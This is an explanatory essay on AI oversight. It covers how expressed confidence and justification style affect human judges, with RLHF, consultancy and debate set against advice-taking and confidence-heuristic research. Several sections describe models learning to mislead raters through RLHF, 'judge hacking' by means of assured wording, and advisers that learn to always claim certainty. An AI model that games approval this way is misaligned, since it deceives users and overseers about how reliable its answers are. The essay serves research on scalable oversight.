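# How expressed confidence and justification style sway human judges of AI recommendations

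## Human judgement as a check on AI advice

Human judgement acts as a check on AI systems at two points. Users decide whether to act on a system's answers. The companies that build these systems also collect people's ratings of answers and train the systems to produce more of what the raters liked. In both cases, the person who accepts or rejects a recommendation is the *judge*, and whoever or whatever gives it is the *adviser*. The check works only as well as the judge can tell good advice from bad, and judges rely partly on how an adviser sounds.

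Suppose a patient has nerve damage after an operation and asks a chatbot whether this was medical malpractice. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use malpractice as an example of a question that may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and this patient has neither. The chatbot firmly answers no and adds four paragraphs on known complications and the standard of care. Along with the answer, the patient gets its *expressed confidence* (how sure the adviser sounds, which may differ from how likely the adviser is to be right) and its *justification* (the reasons given for it). Asking for a fuller explanation will produce more justification, but that may not help much, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.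 They suggest that the user look for something in the explanation that can be used to test the claim.

### Correctness, approval and training score

Whether the chatbot is right about the malpractice claim is separate from whether the patient believes it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives symbols to these two quantities and to a third, the score used in training. R* is correctness, which experts with no time limit would typically have to settle. R-human is approval by an ordinary rater with limited time. R-train is the score that training maximises, usually an automatic stand-in for R-human because asking a person about every answer produced during training would cost too much.

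An AI answer can earn a high training score without winning human approval, or win approval without being correct. Wen and colleagues regard the first problem as less harmful. If a model discovers a kind of text that scores well but that people find absurd, they will see the problem and reject the text. When people approve of a wrong answer, the error goes unnoticed because the answer has convinced the people who would have to catch it.

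### RLHF, consultancy and debate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a language model on human approval. Raters score a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No step in this process uses R*. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), which saves human time, but the AI judge makes errors of its own.

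*Consultancy* is an experimental set-up that isolates the judge's role. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF. A judge faces a question with two possible answers and talks to a single expert, the consultant, who has information the judge lacks. A coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend, so half the time the consultant argues for the wrong answer. The judge asks questions, decides when to end the session and gives a verdict. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) also treats consultancy as a simplified picture of oversight in RLHF, and Zhang and colleagues see the same structure in everyday use, where one person weighs one model's answer. Because of the coin toss, a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time, whereas a judge who always believes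 a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate* between two opposing AI agents as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Each agent answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the judge asks where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent says the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact, but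 each agent had a motive to supply what the other left out.

The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An arithmetic example adapted from the same paper shows how much an opponent could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the halves is too. Bob points to a false half, Alice splits it in turn, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the right total at the start. Irving and colleagues were clear that this is an analogy, and that experiments are needed to find out whether people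 judging arguments in ordinary language do nearly as well.

### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can go wrong by accepting bad advice (*overreliance*) or by rejecting good advice (*underreliance*). One source of overreliance is automation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe as a tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. (Where the advice is a number, researchers can instead measure how far the judge moves towards it, the weight of advice.)

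The counts in the table are invented. An adviser answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group of judges sees the answers in plain wording, and a similar group sees the same answers in more confident wording.

| Wording | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Assured | 76 | 4 | 17 | 3 |

Both rows have 80 correct answers, but the number approved rises from 84 to 93 with the assured wording. Judges approve 17 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12, which raises the false positive rate from 60% to 85%. They also approve four more correct answers, so the share of verdicts that are right barely changes, from 80% to 79%. An experiment that reported only the judges' overall accuracy would miss nearly all of this. Somebody who accepted every answer unread would also score 80%. Recchia and colleagues argue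 that any method of oversight should have to beat that kind of simple deference.

### The argument and what would count against it

The worry about human judgement as a check on AI can now take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Presentation: with correctness held fixed, the way an adviser presents an answer moves the judge's verdict.
2. Checking: where oversight matters most, judges cannot cheaply check the answer.
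3. Training: training rewards the verdict, so it favours whatever presentation wins verdicts.
4. Opposition: an opposing debater does not fully cancel the effect.

If all four are true, training on human verdicts will tend to make AI advice more convincing than its accuracy warrants in the areas where people are least able to notice. Debate would then reduce the problem but not remove it.

The presentation premise is the easiest to test. An experimenter can write up one answer in two ways and randomly assign judges to the versions. A run of large experiments in which the wording made no difference would count against the premise. But judges who are swayed by wording are not necessarily making a mistake. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as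 tone, confidence or crispness without being experts themselves. If advisers who sound sure are right more often, it is sensible to take their confidence into account. The premise would therefore also be much weaker if presentation affected verdicts only when it carried this kind of information, making judges more likely to accept correct answers but not wrong ones. The same applies to justifications, since some reasons give the judge something to check.

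The main support for the checking premise is the kind of work that developers want AI systems to do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that if a task came with known correct answers, developers would train on those and would not need a fallible judge. The remaining work includes summaries of very long documents, records of what a coding agent did, and open-ended research. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that works for twelve hours in a sealed datacentre, doing what would take people a week or two, and returns something like a research paper. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of rewarding such a system correctly when people cannot efficiently judge its work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much AI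 safety research itself consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Easy tests for tasks that looked uncheckable would be evidence against the checking premise, and some exist. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, spares the reader from following the argument, though somebody must still confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Zhang and colleagues discuss a conference organiser who has a long schedule from a language model, with an assurance that it contains no clashes. The organiser can pick one requirement at random and compare it with the records, which takes no expertise, and the model's eloquence doesn't affect the odds of catching an error. Those odds may still be poor. With 200 requirements and one hidden clash, a single check finds it one time in 200, and the organiser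 would have to check 190 requirements for a 95% chance. Each additional check also gives a tired person another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Easy checks therefore count against the premise only where they catch errors at a useful rate and people carry them out reliably.

The training premise follows from what the training algorithm can see. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that judges accept, and *f* the false positive rate. Then

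approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

For the plain wording in the table, approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. A model that kept this wording and learned to answer every question correctly would raise approval to 0.90, while switching to the assured wording would raise it to 0.93 with a fifth of the answers still wrong. An algorithm that maximises approval will therefore select the assured wording, even if nobody intended this. This is *judge hacking*, winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. If judges accepted only one wrong answer in ten, plain wording would start at 0.74 and perfect correctness would add 16 points, so accuracy would be well worth learning. How much the training premise matters thus depends on how well judges can check answers.

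How well human judgement works as a check also depends on the kind of mistakes judges make. In a post on the debate safety case, UK AISI argues that random errors should average out during training and that systematic errors are the concern. A model can learn to exploit a rater's consistent preference for a firmer tone, but it can't reliably exploit random mistakes. Researchers can test whether this happens by measuring correctness, approval and the false positive rate before and after training. It would count against the idea if approval and correctness rose together while the false positive rate stayed the same, or if the tricks models learn worked only on the reward model. The reward model, rather than the raters, scores the language model's answers during this training, and Wen and colleagues note that a trick has to carry over to real people before it can mislead them.

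The opposition premise is the hardest to settle, because the original case for debate is a good one. An opponent can point out that a confident claim has nothing behind it, and can be just as confident in return. If both sides have the same rhetorical tools, their effects might cancel and leave the judge to decide on the facts. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Irving and colleagues raised a version of this problem themselves: a debater might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and no rebuttal might change the judge's mind. Irving and Askell suggest that debate makes strong judges better and weak judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere in between, though they offer the threshold only as an intuition.

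Even if people judge correctly on 99% of the questions they ordinarily meet, trained debaters could steer towards an odd set of questions, most of which fall within the remaining 1%. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers this possibility. One remedy in the post is to let the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human's answer on a small fraction of questions, so that the claim survives only if the argument for it can withstand that many human errors. That fraction has to be measured over some distribution of questions, and it is unclear which one to use.

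The word "fully" makes the opposition premise easy to satisfy, since any remaining effect of style is enough. The size of that effect relative to any accuracy the opponent adds matters more. The strongest evidence against the premise would come from debates in which researchers gave one side a persuasive style, sometimes the side with the right answer and sometimes the side with the wrong one, and found that it won no more often than when it used plain language. The evidence would be stronger still if this result held after both debaters had trained hard to win.

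## Egocentric discounting and the weight people give to advice

Psychologists who study advice have mostly found that people change their minds less than they should after receiving it. The worry about confident AI advice depends on advice changing people's minds, so if this habit carried over to AI, a persuasive style might have less effect.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard experiment has three steps. The judge estimates a quantity, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened. The experimenter then shows the judge someone else's estimate. Finally, the judge gives a revised estimate, often with a bonus for accuracy. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge has moved:

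weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a judge starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of a possible 13 units, so the advice has a weight of 0.38. Staying at 150 would give it a weight of 0, and switching to 163 a weight of 1.

*Egocentric discounting* is the tendency to favor one's own opinion over advice more than accuracy warrants. If the judge and the adviser know about the same amount and make independent errors, judges do best by moving their estimate halfway toward the adviser's, but most people move much less than that.

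Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to a low, medium or high level on a task in which some judgements mattered more than others, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice. Judges typically moved 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice, and further when the adviser had more experience than they did. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share the responsibility. Even they took some advice from novices, as if reluctant to turn down help altogether. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), three studies measured the weight of advice and a fourth measured what people would pay for it. Judges gave good advisers more weight than poor ones but discounted both, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, average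 weights in these and similar experiments are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them each question again with an estimate from a randomly chosen earlier participant. The students gave this advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Students whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others, so people had some sense of how much they knew.

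Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, collected 40 advice-taking experiments and found that people gave advice a weight below 0.5 in at least one condition of every experiment. The average weight across the wider literature is about 0.39, somewhat higher than in the early studies, and it rises to 0.48 when judges have reason to think the advice is good.

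The measure is less reliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then small and a slight revision can produce a weight far outside the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually cap or remove such cases, and this choice can affect the results. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, found that people gave distant advice more weight than close advice, but in two of their three experiments the effect reversed when the analysis included every case.

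### What an average weight can hide

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 70% of people ignore it and 30% adopt it completely. Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Himmelstein and Budescu explain that a low average is therefore largely due to cases in which the judge did not move at all.

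Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies with a model that separates declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but the studies varied widely, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

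This matters for AI oversight because many verdicts don't allow compromise. The patient who asks a chatbot about malpractice can become more or less sure of the claim, but must eventually pursue it or drop it. Similarly, a rater comparing two answers has to pick one and cannot split the choice 30/70.

### The cost of discounting

Some simple algebra shows how much accuracy discounting costs. Suppose that the judge's and adviser's estimates are both right on average, with independent errors. Set the variance of the judge's error (its average squared size) to 1 and call the adviser's *v*. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the error in the revised estimate is

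(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*v*.

The best weight is 1/(1 + *v*). The table shows how much of the judge's original error variance remains with advisers of different quality.

| Adviser's error variance | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the judge's | 51% | 31% | 20% (weight 0.8) |
| Equal to the judge's | 58% | 50% | 50% (weight 0.5) |
| Four times the judge's | 85% | 125% | 80% (weight 0.2) |

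Discounting advice from an equally good adviser reduces accuracy only slightly. Going from 58% to 50% of the variance reduces the typical error by only about 7%. Yaniv's students also got most of the benefit of a second opinion despite discounting it. Advice cut their average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. The best average weight, calculated from the true dates, was 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the students' average. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved accuracy by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

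Discounting advice adds much more error when the adviser is more accurate than the judge. If the adviser's error variance is a quarter of the judge's, a judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 ends up with a typical error 60% larger than necessary. As AI systems become more accurate than the people who use them, the same discounting sacrifices more of the accuracy that their advice could add.

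These figures assume that judges compromise between their own estimate and the adviser's. If judges instead keep their own estimate 70% of the time and copy an equally good adviser's the other 30%, without knowing when the adviser is right, the average weight on advice is still 0.3, but the error variance does not fall because each final answer contains one person's full error.

### Why people discount advice

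Yaniv attributes this discounting to judges knowing the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. This fits his finding that better-informed judges discount more, since they presumably have more reasons. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, later showed how much difference having an opinion makes. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group knew the food, gave a first estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The other group saw six people's estimates, with a letter in place of the food's name.

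The students who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time, and their final estimates were off by an average of 76 calories, compared with 66 for the students who did not know what food they were estimating. Averaging the six numbers would have given an error of about 55. The gap was nearly the same in a second study in which the researchers did not ask anyone for a first estimate, so knowing the food's name was enough to make people favor their own view.

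But remembering the reasons for their own answers may not be why people favour them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each of their answers beside another participant's. On one question, the researchers secretly labelled a made-up number as the participant's own answer and the participant's real answer as the other person's. Three-quarters of the participants said they had not noticed. If people favour their own answers because they remember the reasons for them, these participants should have moved towards the supposed advice. Instead they favoured the number labelled as their own, as did participants in three further experiments.

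People might still invent reasons for any number they believe to be theirs. Trouche and colleagues doubt this because time pressure did not weaken the effect, but people may invent reasons quickly. Soll and Mannes (2011, *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*) found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates. Neither access to reasons nor an inflated view of their own ability adequately explained the difference.

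Another possibility is that discounting is sensible caution. Trouche and colleagues suggest that because other people have their own interests and may mislead, humans evolved to distrust what others tell them unless the source seems competent and honest or offers good arguments. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that outside them, trusting too readily can do serious harm. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an adviser is as precise as the judge but biases every estimate in the same direction by three times the judge's typical error. If the judge's average squared error is 1 without advice, it rises to 1.39 when the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.3, to 2.75 at a weight of 0.5, and to 10 when the judge adopts the advice completely.

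Morin and colleagues are not convinced that caution explains the experimental results. In most of the experiments, the judge sees another participant's answer, with no sign that this person meant to influence anyone. In a group of experiments where participants know that later players will see their guesses, the later players seem to trust those guesses more, although fear of manipulation should make them trust the guesses less. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the evidence.

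Both main explanations of egocentric discounting predict that people will discount a chatbot's advice less than the advice in most of these experiments, which was a bare number from a stranger. A chatbot gives reasons and appears expert in almost every answer. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, they should discount it less when the adviser supplies them. If they discount it out of caution, reasons and apparent expertise should also persuade them to give it more weight.

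### Advice from algorithms

Early work on algorithms suggested that people would be even harder to persuade. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, their main result was that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and became less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. In one task, the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

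Logg and colleagues (2019) found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people rely more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data and traced the effect to people who adopted the advice outright. Both lay people and experts did this more often when the advice came from an algorithm, but those who compromised moved no further towards an algorithm's estimate than towards a person's. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder. This is often reasonable, since algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human judgement in a meta-analysis of 136 studies that the paper cites.

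Researchers disagree partly because they define aversion differently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains that some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others use it whenever people disapprove of one. Results also depend on the measure used. In an experiment from *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with it just as often. The overview in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable, and depends on factors such as the type of task, the user's expertise and whether the user has seen the system make errors.

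That last condition matters for oversight. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments turned against the algorithm after they saw it fail. A judge who cannot check an AI's answers will rarely see it fail, and so is unlikely to develop the same aversion.

### When people could say "I don't know"

Most advice experiments require an answer, but an overseer can often admit that they cannot tell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects people's use of that option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the language model they used got them wrong almost every time, so relying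 on it was more clearly a mistake than it is in most studies of AI advice.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The live system had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. The rates in the repeat were 44% and 3%.

In the next experiment, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Without these stakes, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. With them, people asked the AI for help less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without access to it. The stakes did not significantly change how often people declined to answer.

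Marcoccia and colleagues then reminded participants of the stakes before every question. With AI available, the share of the time people declined rose only from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it now does in search engines, and the results were much the same.

Morin and colleagues note that in older experiments, financial incentives made judges discount advice somewhat less when relying on it more would help them. In the film experiments, incentives made people use bad advice less. Incentives did not eliminate the problem in either case.

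The film experiments show that people can follow advice very readily when they have little idea of the answer themselves. The students who estimated the calories in an unnamed food also had little idea of the answer, yet they were less confident than the students who knew the food. One possible reason for the difference from the film experiments is that these students saw six conflicting numbers, which made the uncertainty obvious, whereas people with a chatbot saw one fluent answer. The film experiments do not show how often AI misleads people in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. They also had no group with a human adviser, so they do not show that AI advice is special. A confident friend might have had the same effect.

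### Does discounting protect an overseer?

Discounting gives some protection against a misleading adviser, as the algebra above shows, but only if the judge can form an opinion of their own. They don't have to state it beforehand, since knowing the name of a food was enough. Someone who receives a summary of a document too long to read may have no independent view of whether the summary is right. Discounting is therefore likely to be strongest where the judge already knows something about the answer, and weakest where oversight depends most on what the AI system says.

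Egocentric discounting also gives people only crude protection against bad advice. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated the advice so that half of it pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Averaged across conditions, people gave the helpful advice a weight of about 0.34 and the unhelpful advice about 0.28. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but an overseer with the same habits would discard most of the good advice and still absorb a substantial part of the bad.

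Judges do not discount advice that agrees with them. If the adviser repeats the judge's first estimate, the judge has no distance to move and the weight of advice is undefined, but the judge may still become more confident. According to *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, such agreement can worsen people's existing overconfidence. A system that learned to tell raters what they already believed would meet little resistance, whether or not those beliefs were right.

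Judges who are equally sceptical of all answers may not change what training rewards. In the invented example from the previous section, raters approved 84% of plainly worded answers and 93% of assured ones. If they rejected a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, whatever the wording, those figures would fall to 67% and 74%, and assured answers would still be approved more often. To remove that advantage, judges would have to be more sceptical of assured answers than of plainly worded ones.

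## The confidence heuristic and why confident advisers are believed

People usually take an adviser's expressed confidence as a sign that the adviser knows the answer, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term in 1995 for the game-theory idea that people with a common goal can pool what they know efficiently by following whoever is more confident. Price and Stone used it in 2004 for people's tendency to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often, even when the adviser is merely overconfident. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) note in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that Price and Stone were unaware of the earlier definition.

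### A rule for people with a shared goal

Pulford and colleagues explain the game-theoretic version of the confidence heuristic with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pasta restaurant. Both would enjoy the Thai food more, but they would rather eat together at the pasta restaurant than fail to agree and not eat together. Ben knows nothing about either place. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one, so Ava argues for it with some confidence. Even if Ava never mentions her sister, it makes sense for Ben to assume that she knows something and go along with her.

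This reasoning assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, which depends on the strength of their evidence, and that listeners are more persuaded by speakers who sound more confident. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that people who behave this way, and who want the same outcome but have different information, will reliably settle on the option that is best for all of them. They regarded matching expressed confidence to certainty as a social norm, while Pulford and colleagues think it might be automatic or even instinctive. Either way, the heuristic fails if too few people do it.

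The confidence heuristic is most useful when people cannot pass on their evidence. Ava could repeat what her sister told her, but someone who thinks a face matches a photograph may struggle to explain why, and can offer little except how certain they are.

### Price and Stone's financial advisers

In Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, which means that stocks given a 70% chance of rising do so about 70% of the time. The extreme adviser was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. In the second and third, the adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was. In the third, it also affected how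 many stocks they thought the adviser had called correctly, and both impressions were related to which adviser they preferred.

A Wake Forest University press release issued before the paper was published, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), adds that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers called the same number correctly. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. Wesson's doctoral thesis, *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (2005), gives the split as 74% to 26% and mentions that the students had received feedback on the advisers' judgements.

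The advisers were right equally often, so a client who only wanted to know which stocks would rise had no reason to prefer either, while one deciding how much to risk on each stock would have done better with the moderate adviser, whose probabilities were closer to the truth. So the students were not responding to a real sign of accuracy. But the advisers were imaginary, and choosing whom to hire is different from accepting a particular answer.

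### Pairs with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues tested the game-theoretic version with real decisions and money. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had an E-FIT, a computer-made likeness of the kind British police use, which the partner could not see. In most rounds, one partner had a good likeness of the culprit and the other had one that did not strongly resemble anybody in the photographs. In the remaining rounds, their evidence was equally strong or equally weak, to hide the pattern. They talked for up to two minutes and then each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the culprit, 20 pence if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

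The partner with strong evidence prevailed in 60.9% of the unequal rounds, meaning that both students chose the culprit. In 31.9% they agreed on a wrong face, and in the other 7.1% they disagreed. People in a pilot study who judged the weak likenesses on their own picked the culprit only 7% of the time, so students with weak evidence learned a good deal from their partners. They also swayed their partners somewhat, since students with strong evidence chose the culprit in 66% of rounds, compared with 73% for people who judged the same likenesses on their own.

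Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on a wrong face as a win for the partner with weak evidence. This probably understates the influence of strong evidence, because the partner who had it sometimes misread a good likeness and may have talked the other into the wrong choice.

The second experiment replaced faces with geometric shapes. Each of 82 participants saw a target shape and judged which of two other shapes was closer to it in size. One partner's target nearly matched one of the options, while the other's was midway between them. The partner with strong evidence now prevailed in 85.8% of rounds and the partner with weak evidence in 7.9%.

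Pulford and colleagues argue that people rely on confidence more when they cannot easily give reasons. The pairs looking at faces had discussed ears, hair and an earring, whereas the pairs comparing shapes had little to discuss except how sure they were. But the shapes were also easier. People with strong evidence who worked alone got 90.5% of the shapes right, compared with 73% of the faces. The shape task also had only two options, so a person with weak evidence would be right about half the time by guessing. Without speaking, partners would have agreed on the right shape in roughly 48% of rounds and on the right face in about 5%. The rise from 60.9% to 85.8% is therefore poor evidence that confidence had become more persuasive.

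The payments gave nobody a reason to bluff. Based on the pilot figures for shapes, a pair who always followed the partner with strong evidence would earn about 38 pence each per round. They would earn about 31 pence each if they always followed the partner with weak evidence, and about 20 if each kept to their own choice. Someone with weak evidence who persuaded their partner by sounding sure would therefore earn about 7 pence less than if they had followed their partner.

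The third experiment again used shapes and compared conversation across a table with instant messages between separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues expected face-to-face pairs to do better because they could see each other's expressions and hear each other's tone of voice, but found no significant difference. Overall, the partner with strong evidence prevailed in 84.8% of rounds. With only 39 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it shows that people can convey what they know through text alone.

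Many of these exchanges were only a few words long, and the pairs who communicated by text seldom discussed confidence explicitly. Instead, the person with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of rounds. Participants who more often suggested an answer first also prevailed more often, even in rounds where their own evidence was weak. Speaking first without suggesting an answer was not associated with prevailing. More dominant and less open people were more persuasive, but only when their evidence was weak. Pulford and colleagues see this as a way for less informed people to prevail.

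These experiments varied the strength of people's evidence and let them express it as they liked. They show that better evidence makes people more confident and more persuasive, but they don't show how much of the persuasion was due to confidence, because answering quickly or describing a face well could also have helped. Price and Stone's experiments isolate confidence better because their two advisers were equally accurate but differed in confidence.

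In Pulford and colleagues' experiments, the more confident person was also usually right. Wesson describes a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek that separated cases where the most confident person was right from cases where they were wrong. Pairs chose the more confident member's answer 89% of the time when it was correct and 62% when it was wrong. In groups of five, the figures for the most confident member were 85% and 40%. People could therefore tell good answers from bad to some extent, but the most confident person still often persuaded them of a wrong one. Some of that influence may have come from other habits of confident people, such as talking more or refusing to back down.

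In Wesson's nine experiments, which expressed confidence in everyday phrases instead of numbers, people relied more on the speaker's confidence when they were less confident themselves. Judges with no view of their own, whom egocentric discounting protects least, are therefore also the most inclined to judge advice by how sure the adviser sounds.

### How much "certain" tells a judge

Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The adviser says "certain" for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and "unsure" for the rest. A second adviser is equally accurate but has learned to say "certain" every time.

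| Adviser | "Certain", right | "Certain", wrong | "Unsure", right | "Unsure", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Always certain | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The first adviser is right 48 times out of 56 (86%) when it says "certain" but only 12 times out of 44 (27%) when it says "unsure", so it is sensible for a judge to heed the difference. When the second adviser says "certain", the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the same as if the adviser had expressed no confidence level. A judge who learned what "certain" means from the first adviser and has not noticed the change will overestimate that chance by 26 percentage points.

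The damage can also be gradual. If the first adviser said "certain" with half of the wrong answers instead of a fifth, the answers marked "certain" would be right 71% of the time. Greater confidence is harmless if it is added only to right answers. If the adviser said "certain" with all 60 right answers and still only 8 wrong ones, the answers marked "certain" would be right 88% of the time. The word is informative only to the extent that the adviser uses it more often when right than when wrong.

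Now suppose the judge accepts every "certain" answer and rejects every "unsure" one. If the adviser calls every answer "certain", the number accepted rises from 56 to 100, even though the answers are no more accurate. The judge's false positive rate rises from 20% to 100%. An adviser rewarded for acceptance therefore has an incentive to always say "certain".

### The used-car dealer

Ava has no such reward, because if she persuades Ben to go to a bad restaurant, she has to eat there too. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who confidently promises a customer that a car is good for at least another five years. The dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but they obviously want different things, so the customer is unlikely to take the dealer's confidence as a reason to buy.

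The same change of incentives would spoil the experiment with shapes. If the partner with weak evidence earned 40 pence whenever the other person followed their suggestion, right or wrong, that partner would always gain by bluffing. According to Wesson, Thomas and McFadyen recognised that people misstate their confidence for several reasons, including a wish to make a good impression.

Knowing how dealers make money protects the dealer's customer, but judges do not always know what an adviser gains from being believed. Training on approval rewards a language model when a rater accepts its answer, as a sale rewards the dealer, but a user who does not notice this incentive may listen to the model as Ben listens to Ava. Even the customer's protection is only a prediction, because Pulford and colleagues studied partners with identical interests and left open whether the heuristic works the same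 way when people are partly competing.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Advisers might overstate their confidence because judges seem to dislike uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) examined that dislike in 11 studies with 4,806 people. In several studies, participants read advice about that day's basketball or baseball games before predicting the results. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets, but the wording differed. Some advisers began by saying that they were not sure, while others expressed uncertainty about the game itself, for example by giving a team a 57% chance of winning (*Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, Chicago Booth Review, 2020).

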